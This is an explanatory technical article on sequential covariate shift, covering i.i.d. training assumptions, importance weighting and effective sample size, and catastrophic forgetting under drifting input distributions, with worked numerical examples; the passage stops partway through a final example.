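# Sequential covariate shift: what happens when the input distribution drifts during training

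## What is covariate shift, and what does i.i.d. training assume?

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs while the rule that links inputs to correct answers stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. A common example, used in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), is two hospitals that treat different mixes of patients, while the same symptoms point to the same disease in both. A diagnostic model trained on one hospital's records may do badly at the other.

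In offline covariate shift, a model trains on one fixed distribution and is tested on another. In sequential covariate shift, the input distribution changes during training. Data arrive in batches, each available for a limited time, in an order the learner cannot change. For example, a wildlife classifier might train on camera-trap pictures month by month as summer turns to winter. Both forms violate the assumption behind most machine-learning methods that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes separately from one fixed distribution.

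### Where training relies on i.i.d. data

Supervised learning starts from pairs (x, y) of an input and its label, and supposes that some unknown distribution P produces them. For a model with parameters θ, the loss ℓ(θ; x, y) is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The quantity to make small is the risk, the expected loss over everything P might produce:

R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Nobody can compute R directly, because P is unknown. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) puts an average over n training examples in its place and picks the θ that makes this average smallest:

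R_n(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

For any fixed θ, R_n is an unbiased estimate of R as long as the examples are identically distributed according to P, even if they are not independent. Independence makes the variance of the estimate shrink in proportion to 1/n. A thousand copies of one randomly chosen patient's record all come from the right distribution, but they give no better an estimate than a single record. R_n estimates the risk under the training distribution, which is the risk we care about only if the test data come from the same distribution. Liu and Ziebart (2017) point out in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* that without this match, minimising the training loss guarantees nothing about performance on the test distribution.

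Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way of doing the minimising. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators* (2018) traces it to Robbins and Monro's work of 1951. Computing the gradient of R_n over millions of examples before every small step would be far too slow, so SGD takes a mini-batch of m examples, averages their gradients into g_k, and updates

θ_(k+1) = θ_k − γ_k g_k

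where γ_k is the step size. Each g_k is noisy. But if the mini-batch is a uniform random draw from the stored data, the expected value of g_k is exactly the full gradient of R_n. The reason, as *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory* (2026) explains, is linearity: the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. So the steps point the right way on average, even though any single one may not.

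Uniform sampling from a stored file gives unbiased gradients of R_n even if the examples were stored in a lopsided order, because the sampling doesn't depend on that order. With stored data, the i.i.d. assumption therefore matters for using R_n to estimate R, but not for using g_k to estimate the gradient of R_n. A learner that takes its examples straight from a stream has no file to sample from, so the incoming examples themselves have to be i.i.d. draws from the target distribution. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) states the basic algorithm in this form, with a sequence of i.i.d. random variables among its inputs.

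Checking the trained model also relies on the i.i.d. assumption. R_n is unbiased for a fixed θ, but ERM chose θ because it did well on those n examples, so the training loss makes the model look better than it is. The standard remedy is to hold out a random part of the data (a "fold") and measure the loss there. A random split guarantees that the fold resembles the training data, but we need the i.i.d. assumption to conclude that future data will resemble both. Under covariate shift, the loss on the fold is therefore no longer guaranteed to reflect the loss on future data. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine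 had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Covariate shift is one of several kinds of change in the data, which need different remedies. A joint distribution can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y), and in each kind of shift one factor stays fixed while another changes.

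- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. A classifier learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to label cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat.
- **Label shift:** P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. In winter more of a clinic's patients have flu, but flu brings on the same fever and cough as it did in July.
- **Concept drift:** P(y|x) itself changes. The same coat is fashionable one year and not the next.

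The cartoon and fashion examples come from Dive into Deep Learning, which calls the last kind "concept shift" and offers a rule of thumb for telling the other two apart. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input. Diseases cause symptoms, so by this rule medical diagnosis belongs under label shift, which conflicts with the hospital example. If flu is simply more common at one hospital, a cough there is more likely to mean flu, so P(y|x) has changed. The hospital example is covariate shift only when the recorded inputs include whatever makes the disease more common, such as the patients' ages.

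The textbook describes a real startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the startup took its healthy samples from university students. The textbook calls this extreme covariate shift and says conventional methods probably could not have corrected it. The problem was arguably worse than covariate shift, because practically every older man in the sample was ill, which made the relationship between age and disease wrong as well as the mix of ages.

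We have to assume some limit on how the data distribution can change. If every label "cat" could change to "dog" while the pictures stayed the same, no method working from unlabelled pictures could detect the change. Covariate shift is a useful restriction because the learner's existing labelled examples remain correct, although their proportions no longer match the new input distribution.

### Correcting the proportions

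In the offline setting the learner has labelled examples from a training density p_train(x) and wants a small risk under a test density p_test(x). Since P(y|x) is common to both, the test risk is

R_test(θ) = ∫∫ ℓ(θ; x, y) p(y|x) p_test(x) dy dx

Multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) changes nothing in value, but it turns the expression into an average over training data:

R_test(θ) = ∫∫ [p_test(x)/p_train(x)] ℓ(θ; x, y) p(y|x) p_train(x) dy dx = E_train[w(x) ℓ(θ; x, y)]

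with w(x) = p_test(x)/p_train(x). This ratio is the importance weight. Weighting each training loss by w(x) before averaging gives an unbiased estimate of the test risk, from training labels alone. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of slides from a short course on transfer learning, show where the covariate-shift assumption does its work. The general correction is a ratio of joint densities over x and y, and the P(y|x) factors cancel only because they are equal. Under concept drift they would not, and weights computed from inputs alone would be wrong.

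The division also requires p_train(x) > 0 wherever p_test(x) > 0, which is called the overlap condition. If a kind of input appears in testing but never in training, its weight would be infinite, and in practice there is no training example to apply it to.

The densities themselves are usually unknown, but the ratio is easier to get at. Dive into Deep Learning describes a common recipe: mix equal numbers of training and test inputs, train a classifier to tell them apart, and take its odds that a point came from the test set as that point's weight, preferably with a cap on the largest values. This requires test inputs but no test labels. (On a stream, where the target may move before enough inputs have arrived, estimating the ratio is a harder problem.)

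### A worked example

If a training set has 1,000 points, 900 of type A and 100 of type B, and the test set reverses the proportions to 10% A and 90% B, then each A point has a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and each B point has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Suppose a model's average loss is 0.1 on type A and 0.5 on type B. The unweighted training average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, far below the true test risk of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46. The weighted training average is (900 × 1/9 × 0.1 + 100 × 9 × 0.5)/1,000 = 0.46, which matches the test risk. But the 100 type B points now carry 90% of the total weight, and the effect of any chance quirk in them is multiplied by nine.

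The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures this. Σw = 100 + 900 = 1,000 and Σw² = 900/81 + 100 × 81 ≈ 8,111, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/8,111, or about 123. The 1,000 weighted points estimate the test risk roughly as precisely as 123 points from the test distribution would. *FOSSIL* (2025), a paper on weighting small and imbalanced datasets, links the formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where pollsters have the same problem with under-sampled groups.

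The figure of 123 is approximate because the formula contains the weights but not the losses. The formula's derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) treats the weights as unrelated to the quantity being averaged. In the example, the 900 A points are as many as 9,000 test points would contain, while the 100 B points are as many as 111 test points would contain. The figure of 123 is right if losses have the same mean and spread in both groups, but 111 is better if the means are equal and only the B losses vary.

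Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that in the large-sample limit, adding features can never raise the effective sample size and can lower it fast. If each point has a second, independent feature with the same 90/10 reversal, the effective sample size falls from 123 to about 15. A third such feature lowers it to about 2. They also restate a known bound on the gap between a model's weighted training loss and its test risk. The bound grows as one over the square root of the effective fraction of the sample, so at 12% it is nearly three times looser than with no shift. A looser bound doesn't prove that the model is worse, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above.

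### When weighting is unnecessary

Whether the weights are needed depends on whether the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true labelling rule. In a result that later work builds on, Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that if the model is misspecified, so that no setting does, the best weights with unlimited data are the density ratios. If it is well-specified, the best weights are all equal, which is ordinary maximum likelihood.

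Feng and Tian give a short argument that covariate shift doesn't change the best parameter when the model is well specified. At any fixed input x, the expected log loss of a parameter θ exceeds that of the true parameter θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their two predicted distributions, a measure of difference that is never negative. So θ* does at least as well as any other parameter at every x, and therefore on average over any distribution of x.

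A misspecified model has to compromise, and the inputs decide the compromise. Go back to types A and B, and suppose that labels average 0 for A and 1 for B, while the model may predict only one number for everybody. Under squared loss the best single number is the average label, which is 0.1 on the training data and 0.9 on the test data. No quantity of unweighted training data closes that gap. Weighting does, and so, in part, does a gentler version that raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1:

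| λ | Weight of A, B | Effective sample size | Fitted number | Avoidable test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1, 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1/3, 3 | 360 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 1 (full weighting) | 1/9, 9 | 123 | 0.9 | 0 |

The last column leaves out sampling noise, which grows as the effective sample size falls. If A and B labels instead had the same average and spread, the one-number model would be well-specified. The weighted and unweighted fits would then both centre on the right answer, so weighting would have no benefit and would give about eight times the variance.

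Shimodaira's optimality results assumed unlimited data, and in the well-specified case he compared ordinary maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) removed both limitations in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They proved that once the number of training examples n exceeds some threshold, the excess test loss of the unweighted fit is at most of order Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information under the training and test inputs, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in each parameter. They also proved that no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The bound holds even if the density ratio is unbounded, in which case the usual guarantees for weighting fail.

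The shift can still increase the amount of data needed, and reweighting cannot remove that increase. In their linear-regression example, training inputs follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and test inputs have their mean shifted by a vector α and their standard deviation scaled by σ. The trace is then ‖α‖² + σ²d. With ten dimensions, an unchanged standard deviation and a mean shift of length 10, the trace rises from 10 to 110, so the same error bound requires eleven times as much data.

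Ge and colleagues also confirm that when the model is misspecified, the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong answer while the weighted fit converges to the right one, though their guarantee for weighting requires a limit on the largest weight. Shimodaira had already noted that intermediate weights work best with a moderate sample and a model of doubtful quality, as with λ = 0.5 in the table. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, avoid choosing a single λ by fitting a linear model at many values of λ and averaging the fits. They compute each fit's share of the average from labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs. When the model is misspecified, the average does as well in the limit as the best mixture of those fits. When the model is correct, a penalty that grows with the sample size pushes the mixture back towards no weighting.

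It is less clear how far this should reassure anyone training a large neural network. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are flexible enough to be "approximately" well-specified, which would make weighting mostly unnecessary. That is plausible, but their theorem covers models that are exactly well-specified, and their worked examples are linear regression, logistic regression and phase retrieval (recovering a signal from squared measurements). However, they also cite a 2023 proof by Ma and colleagues that unweighted fitting is suboptimal under covariate shift for a class of very flexible kernel methods, even though the class contains the true function. With finite data, a model that can represent the right answer everywhere can still be accurate mainly where the training inputs were concentrated.

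## What changes when the inputs drift during training?

In sequential covariate shift, each batch D_t (for t = 1, 2, …, T) has its own input distribution P_t(x) but shares the labelling rule P(y|x) with all the others:

P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) P(y|x)

For the wildlife classifier, P_1 might be mostly deer in green undergrowth and P_7 mostly deer in snow. After batch t, the learner holds parameters θ_t and perhaps some stored information I_t. When the next batch arrives, it has only θ_t, I_t and D_(t+1) to work with. This description follows *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020), which uses it for continual learning, the wider field that studies training on changing data. The paper doesn't specify what I_t contains. It could be nothing, a few old examples, or every batch so far, and the choice matters a lot.

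### How much change counts as a shift?

Khan, Syed and Durrani (2025), in *Adapting to Fragmented and Evolving Data*, give a formal definition. A sequential covariate shift occurs at step t if

D_KL(P_t ‖ P_(t+1)) > ε

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the input distributions of neighbouring batches and ε is a threshold that the user picks. The formula covers only the inputs. That P(y|x) stays fixed is a separate assumption.

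Sequential covariate shift differs from the offline case in three ways. First, the batches come in a fixed order, so the final model depends on the path training took. Second, at time t the learner can see only batches 1 to t. Third, small shifts can add up to a large one.

Khan and colleagues' definition lets the learner go back to any past batch, so limited memory is not part of it. Their own method, which penalises parameter changes using Fisher information, nevertheless keeps only two batches at a time. *Efficient Learning Under Density Shift in Incremental Settings Using Cramér-Rao-Based Regularization* (Khan and Syed, 2025), an earlier paper, had a stricter version in which the learner can look back only at the previous batch.

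Because the threshold applies to the divergence between neighbouring batches, it can miss slow drift entirely. Suppose a single input feature is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean rises by 0.1 per batch. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference of their means, so between neighbours it is 0.1²/2 = 0.005. With ε = 0.01, no step would count as a shift under the definition. But after 50 steps the mean has moved by 5, and the divergence from the first batch is 5²/2 = 12.5, 2,500 times the divergence between neighbours.

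A more intuitive measure is how often the best possible classifier could tell which of two batches an input came from. It would be right 52% of the time for batches 1 and 2, barely better than chance, and 99.4% of the time for batches 1 and 51.

The divergence grows this fast only because every step goes in the same direction, so sequential shift does not always compound. If each step of 0.1 went up or down at random, the expected divergence after 50 steps would be 0.25. If the mean jumped back and forth between 0 and 1, the divergence at each step would be 0.5, but the mean would never be more than 1 from where it started.

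The divergence between neighbours also depends on the number of features. KL divergences add up over independent features, so a hundred features that each move by 0.1 give 0.5, compared with 0.005 for one feature. A sensible ε for one dataset may therefore be useless for another. Khan and Syed also define a divergence from a fixed reference distribution, which would catch the slow drift in the example, but they point out that the reference remains inexact until all the batches have arrived.

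### Where drift comes from

Some drift happens because the world changes over time. Seasons change what a camera trap records, and recordings of a speaker vary with the room, the microphone and the speaker's mood. Other drift comes from changing where the data is collected. If a model is trained at one hospital and then at the next, its input distribution shifts even if no hospital's patients ever change.

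Drift can also come from the order of the training data. Khan and colleagues built one of their test streams by sorting Amazon reviews by product category, so the model trained on books, then electronics, then clothing. The reviews themselves had not changed over time, and shuffling them would have removed the drift.

Khan and Syed go further and count splitting a dataset into batches as a source of covariate shift, because they treat every batch as its own distribution. This stretches the term, since batches from a random split all come from one distribution and differ only by chance. Chance differences can still be as large as real ones. Two random batches of 200 points from a distribution with variance 1 typically differ in their means by about 0.1, the same size as a step in the Gaussian example.

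Finally, the learner may cause the drift. In active learning, the model is used to choose the unlabelled examples whose labels are expected to help it most. As the model improves, the choices change, and so does P_t(x). *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) mentions active learning as one of the common ways that data arrive piecemeal. Camera-trap pictures from different months can still be independent draws from different distributions, but an active learner's next batch depends on the labels it got in the last one, so the data are no longer independent either. P(y|x) stays fixed as long as the choice uses only the inputs and past data. If the person supplying the data drops examples because of their labels, P(y|x) changes as well, and this is no longer covariate shift.

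### Similar names for other problems

*Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies "continuous covariate shift". The learner starts with a labelled dataset from one initial distribution, then receives only unlabelled inputs, one per round in the basic setup, from a distribution that keeps changing. It therefore has to keep reusing the initial labelled data, reweighted as a later section explains. In sequential covariate shift, each batch comes with its own labels, so the learner can fit the new region directly.

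They therefore need the extra assumption that the density ratio between current and initial inputs never exceeds some constant. The Gaussian stream violates this assumption at the first step unless the inputs are bounded, because the ratio of two normal densities with different means grows without limit in one tail.

Data can arrive in a stream without its distribution drifting. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) studies when enough target inputs have arrived, one after another, to confirm that a given set of weights works. In its basic setting, the source and target distributions are both fixed, as in offline covariate shift.

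The closest setting in the continual-learning literature is domain-incremental learning. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) describes it as learning the same kind of problem in changing contexts, such as driving in different weather or recognising objects indoors and then outdoors. At test time the model is not given the context an input came from, and it must use a single mapping from inputs to labels for all contexts, which is very nearly a fixed P(y|x).

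Definitions vary. *LTLZinc* (2025), a benchmark for continual learning, defines domain-incremental learning as changing inputs with a fixed distribution of labels, P(y). A fixed P(y) is neither necessary nor sufficient for covariate shift. Foxes may be 10% of the animals in summer pictures and 40% in winter ones, so P(y) changes even though each picture's correct label stays the same. *Seq-to-Final* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2024), a benchmark of artificial shifts in image data, includes a shift that renumbers ten equally common classes in reverse, so that class 0 becomes class 9 and so on. Every label is as common as before, but the labelling rule is completely different. If the images were also rotated, the result would meet the *LTLZinc* condition but would not be covariate shift.

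"Internal covariate shift" is a different phenomenon, despite the name. The term comes from the 2015 paper by Ioffe and Szegedy that introduced batch normalisation, a technique for rescaling the signals inside a neural network. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so whenever training changes the earlier layers, the later ones receive inputs from a different distribution. This happens even if the training data are i.i.d.

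### Offline and sequential shift compared

| | Offline covariate shift | Sequential covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Input distributions | Two, one for training and one for testing | One for each batch, and possibly another for testing |
| What the learner knows, and when | All the labelled training data from the start, often with unlabelled test inputs | At step t, batches up to t at most; nothing about later ones |
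| Does order matter? | No, the learner can shuffle | Yes, if it updates batch by batch and cannot keep everything |
| What the learner stores | The whole training set | Anything from no old data to every past batch |
| Target distribution | The fixed test distribution | A fixed test set, the next batch, or the average of all batches |

The last row causes the most confusion, since researchers can report success on one target while the reader has another in mind. Khan and colleagues use three different targets in one paper. The introduction describes a fixed test distribution and shifting training batches, the experiments measure accuracy on held-out examples from the current batch, and one of the theorems concerns convergence to the best parameters for the "global distribution".

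### How the target changes what success means

Suppose the one-number model from the previous section, with label 0 for type A and 1 for type B, is trained on five equal batches in which the share of type B rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Under squared loss, the best number for any target distribution is its share of type B. A fit to all five batches gives 0.5, and a fit to the last batch alone gives 0.9.

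| Target | Best number | Avoidable error of 0.5 | Avoidable error of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set that resembles batch 1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Average of all five batches | 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| A next batch that resembles batch 5 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0 |

Which fit is better depends on the inputs the model will be used on. A model that no longer fits the early batches can still work well if only the next inputs matter, but it will do poorly on a test set that looks like the first batch.

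Zhang and colleagues use a more demanding standard. They compare the learner's loss in each round with the loss of the best model for that round, and average the differences. No fixed number can reach zero by this measure. Over batches 2 to 5, the pooled fit of 0.5 has an average avoidable error of 0.06, even though it used all five batches in advance. A learner that always predicts with its fit to the previous batch is off by 0.2 each time and does slightly better, with an average of 0.04.

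This conflict does not arise when the model is well specified and data is unlimited, because the true parameters suit every target. Otherwise, choosing a target also means choosing which inputs the model may get wrong.

The same trade-off appears at scale. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly snapshots of the web, from 2013 to 2024, one month at a time. They reported each model's log-perplexity (its average loss in predicting the next word or word fragment, where lower is better) relative to that of a model trained once on all the months together. Models trained only on each new month scored −0.011 on the current month and 0.082 on earlier months. Dividing each month's training equally among all the months so far gave the opposite pattern, with 0.044 on the current month and 0.001 on earlier months.

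Which method is better depends on whether we want a model of the web today or of the whole decade. (This isn't pure covariate shift. Facts change as well as topics, so the right continuation of a sentence may differ between 2014 and 2024.)

In some settings, accuracy on past data doesn't matter. Ji and colleagues define success as accuracy on the final time period only and explicitly leave forgetting out of the objective. Old data are useful in their setting only if they help with the final period, which has too few examples to train a good model on its own.

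Even an average over all batches can hide whether a model forgot what it had learned or failed to learn anything new. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) gives the example of a model with 0% accuracy on the first task and 100% on the second, which has the same average as a model with the scores reversed.

### Storing and shuffling all the batches

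Suppose now that the learner keeps every batch, waits until the end, shuffles the lot and trains a fresh model. If batch t has n_t of the n examples, then picking a stored example at random means picking batch t with probability π_t = n_t/n and then an example from that batch. Averaged over the batches, the distribution of the pick is

Σ π_t P_t(x) P(y|x) = P_mix(x) P(y|x), where P_mix(x) = Σ π_t P_t(x)

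The labelling rule factors out of the sum because all the batches share it. This leaves an ordinary training set with one input distribution, the mixture P_mix, and the correct labels. SGD can sample from it like any other stored dataset, so the original order of the batches has no effect. The pooled examples are not quite i.i.d., because the number from each batch is fixed instead of random, but if the examples are independent, this can only reduce the variance of the average loss. Under concept drift, the rule would not factor out, and pooling would mix old labels with new ones that contradict them.

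van de Ven and colleagues have a notation that makes the same point from the other side. They describe every observation in a stream as a draw from a mixture of underlying distributions, with mixing probabilities that may vary over time. Shuffling replaces those varying probabilities with constant ones.

The pooled mixture can still differ from the target. If one month supplied ten times as many pictures as the others, it dominates P_mix, which will then differ from a target that counts all months equally. But this is now offline covariate shift, so the importance weights from the previous section apply, and they are unusually well behaved here. Since P_mix(x) is at least π_t P_t(x) everywhere, the weight for a target equal to batch t can never exceed 1/π_t. With five equal batches, no weight is above 5, and in large samples the effective sample size of the reweighted pool is at least that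 of the target batch alone.

There is no such limit if the target is a future batch. In the Gaussian example, the first 51 batches pool into a mixture centred on 2.5, while the next batch is centred on 5.1.

A cruder remedy for the mismatch is to train on the pooled history and then train a little further (fine-tune) on the period of interest. Ji and colleagues compared 16 methods on sequences of altered images. Most of the sequences had 4,000 examples in the final period and 16,000 before it. Methods that ignored the order of the earlier periods and then adapted to the last one tended to do well. The methods they tested that used the order did no better.

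An experiment by van de Ven and colleagues on handwritten digits shows how much harm the order of training data can do by itself. They divided the ten digits into five pairs and trained a network on one pair after another. In the domain-incremental version of the task, the network puts each digit into one of two classes, such as even or odd, and a digit's correct class never changes. After training in sequence, the network had 60.13% accuracy over all the digits, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of network reached 98.59% when trained for the same number of steps on all the pairs mixed together. The network was therefore large enough for the task, but in sequential training it no longer saw the earlier pairs while learning the later ones.

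### When does order do damage?

Order can therefore do this damage only if the learner updates sequentially and cannot keep all the data. Some models can avoid the damage even then, because a small I_t can hold everything about the past data that affects the fit. The one-number model can reproduce the pooled fit exactly, whatever the order, from a running total and a count. Linear regression by least squares can do the same with a fixed number of sums.

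No such compact summary is known for neural networks in general. Knoblauch and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that an algorithm guaranteed to remain acceptable on every earlier task needs what they call perfect memory, which roughly means retaining enough information to determine which parameters would still satisfy all the past tasks. Their theorem covers arbitrary sequences of tasks, including much harder ones than covariate shift, so it doesn't rule out solutions that need less memory when the drift is mild. It helps explain why methods that store old examples tend to beat methods that only limit how the parameters change.

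Even when all the earlier data is kept, a deep network can end up less accurate if each round of training starts from the previous round's parameters. Ash and Adams split the CIFAR-10 image collection into two random halves, so the inputs did not drift. They trained an 18-layer network on the first half and then continued on the full set. It reached 74.4% accuracy on held-out images, against 78.0% for a network trained on the full set from scratch. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, lost only half a percentage point (33.3% against 33.8%).

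Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, found that as an image classifier stored more of its past examples, it forgot less but became worse at learning new classes. When it stored all of them, resetting the parameters before each new task restored its ability to fit the data. The shuffling argument therefore holds only if the model both stores all its data and restarts from fresh parameters, because parameters carried over from earlier rounds still depend on the order in which the data came.

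Sometimes the data can't be kept for retraining because they are too sensitive or the right to use them expires. But often the obstacle is retraining rather than storage. Cho and colleagues quote cloud prices of over $30 an hour for a machine with eight A100 processors, against less than $25 a month to store a terabyte. In Li and colleagues' experiments, retraining from scratch roughly every two years took 1.16 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) over seven models, while updating one model month by month took at most 440 billion.

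## Why does a model forget if the labelling rule never changes?

A model can lose accuracy on inputs it has already learned even if every label it receives is correct, as the digit experiment in the previous section showed. Deep networks are hard to analyse, but linear regression can forget in the same way, and we can calculate exactly how much it forgets.

### The gradient on a single batch

Suppose a linear model predicts wᵀx, where x is a list of features and w a list of weights, and the loss is half the squared error. (The half only cancels a factor of 2 in the gradient.) The expected loss on batch t is

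L_t(w) = ½ E_t[(wᵀx − y)²]

where E_t is an average over the inputs and labels of batch t. Its gradient is

∇L_t(w) = E_t[x(xᵀw − y)] = H_t w − E_t[xy], with H_t = E_t[xxᵀ]

Let w_t* be weights that fit batch t best. The gradient is zero there, so E_t[xy] = H_t w_t*. Substituting this gives

∇L_t(w) = H_t(w − w_t*)

H_t depends only on the inputs and describes which directions in feature space they cover, and how strongly. For example, if a feature is zero in every input of the batch, the gradient for its weight is zero, so training on the batch doesn't change that weight.

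Pooled training minimises the average of these losses, with each batch counted by its share π_t of the examples. The pooled gradient is

∇L_pool(w) = Σ π_t H_t(w − w_t*) = H(w − w_pool)

where H = Σ π_t H_t and w_pool is the best fit to the pool. A learner that takes its mini-batches from batch t gets ∇L_t on average. As an estimate of the pooled gradient, this has a bias of

∇L_t(w) − ∇L_pool(w) = (H_t − H)(w − w_pool) + H_t(w_pool − w_t*)

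The term with w_pool − w_t* arises because batch t and the pool may have different best fits. It vanishes if the model is well-specified, since the true weights then fit every batch best. The term with H_t − H arises because batch t's inputs cover different directions from the pool's. It vanishes once the learner reaches w_pool, but until then the learner is corrected only in the directions that batch t covers. So a model can forget for two separate reasons: it may be unable to represent the rule, or each batch may show only part of the rule.

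In a drifting stream, the learner takes many steps in a row with almost the same bias. If each step instead drew batch t at random with probability π_t, the biases at any given w would average to zero.

The same matrices determine how much a change in weights raises the loss on old data. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, shows that if a learner's weights move by Δ from the best fit on an old batch A, its loss on A rises by exactly ½ΔᵀH_AΔ. Moving the weights in a direction that A's inputs never cover does not change the loss on A. The formula assumes fixed features, as in linear regression or when training changes only the last layer.

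A rougher version holds for other losses. One small step on the new batch changes the old batch's loss by about minus the step size times the inner product of the two batches' gradients, so the step helps both batches if their gradients point the same way. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) add up these inner products over a whole run of SGD. Their bound on the rise in old training loss is minus this total, plus a term that grows with the squared step sizes. It requires the loss to be smooth but not convex. When a model has just converged on the old batch, that batch's gradient is almost zero, so the first steps on new data raise its loss very little. The loss rises more once the weights have moved and the old batch's gradient begins to oppose the new batch's.

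### When no single fit suits both batches

Suppose the true rule is y = x², the model is a straight line, and the labels contain no noise. Inputs are spread uniformly over [0, 1] in the first batch and over [1, 2] in the second. The best line is y = x − 1/6 for the first batch and y = 3x − 13/6 for the second. The table gives the mean squared error of each line and of the best line for both batches pooled.

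| Line | Error on [0, 1] | Error on [1, 2] | Error over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| After batch 1: y = x − 1/6 | 1/180 | 241/180 | 121/180 |
| After batch 2: y = 3x − 13/6 | 241/180 | 1/180 | 121/180 |
| Pooled: y = 2x − 2/3 | 16/180 | 16/180 | 16/180 |

Training on the second batch raises the error on the old range from 0.006 to 1.34. The overall error doesn't change, because the learner loses as much accuracy on the old range as it gains on the new one. The line fitted to both batches together has a much lower overall error, although its error on each range is 16 times that of the line fitted to that range alone.

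Störk's formula gives the same figure. The intercept falls by 2 and the slope rises by 2, so the prediction at x changes by 2x − 2, and the average square of that over [0, 1] is 4/3, or 240/180. Adding the original 1/180 gives 241/180. (The half drops out because the table uses the whole squared error.)

The example also shows the gradient bias. At the pooled line, the gradient for the slope is +1/12 on the old range and −1/12 on the new one. In pooled training these sum to zero, so the line doesn't move. A learner trained only on the new range gets −1/12 and makes the line steeper, so it would move away from the pooled fit even if it started there.

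Returning to the old batch doesn't help if the learner trains to convergence each time. Training on a range leads to the same best line from any starting point, so after a hundred alternations the error on the range trained on second to last is still 241/180. Störk describes the general case as an unavoidable floor, because if two batches cover the same direction and their best fits differ along it, no single set of weights can be the best fit to both.

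In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) extend this analysis to a wider class of losses, with one pass of SGD over each batch. They focus mainly on strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction, so each batch has exactly one best fit. They measure forgetting by how much the squared distance between the weights and each old best fit has grown since training on that batch ended. As the number of examples per batch grows, their upper bound on forgetting approaches twice the average squared gap between the earlier best fits and the last one, plus a term for sampling noise. For the two lines, the squared gap is 2² + 2² = 8, so this part of the bound is 16, while the actual forgetting, by their measure, is 8.

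A straight line forgets easily partly because its slope and intercept affect the prediction at every x. *KASAM* (van Deventer, Janse van Rensburg and Bosman, 2022) gives a similar demonstration with a line and two input ranges, and proposes splines as an alternative. Its spline model is a sum of bumps, each zero outside a short interval, so at most four parameters affect the prediction at any one input. Training on one range therefore leaves the parameters for a distant range unchanged. In the terms of Störk's formula, the whole update lies in directions that the old inputs don't cover.

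Some interference remains where old and new bumps overlap. This protection also limits generalization, because a region without training data keeps its initial values whatever the model learns elsewhere. A sum of one-variable splines cannot represent every function of several inputs. Van Deventer and colleagues' extended model can, but it was more prone to forgetting.

A quadratic model removes the misspecification. It fits y = x² exactly on [0, 1], so the gradient on [1, 2] is zero and the learner forgets nothing. This requires noiseless labels or unlimited data. If each batch instead has n labels with noise variance σ², a quadratic trained to convergence on the second batch has an expected squared error of about 3σ²/n on [1, 2], but about 255σ²/n on [0, 1], where it is extrapolating. (The 255 is the trace from Ge and colleagues' bound, with [1, 2] as the training range and [0, 1] as the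 test range.) With 1,000 labels per batch and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the error on [0, 1] is about 0.0026, which is 85 times the error after the first batch but far below the line's 1.34.

### When each batch shows only part of the rule

Forgetting can also happen when one set of weights fits every label perfectly. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero, and the true weights are w* = (0, 1). The first batch contains only the input (1, 0), whose label is 0. The second contains only (0.71, 0.71), whose label is 0.71.

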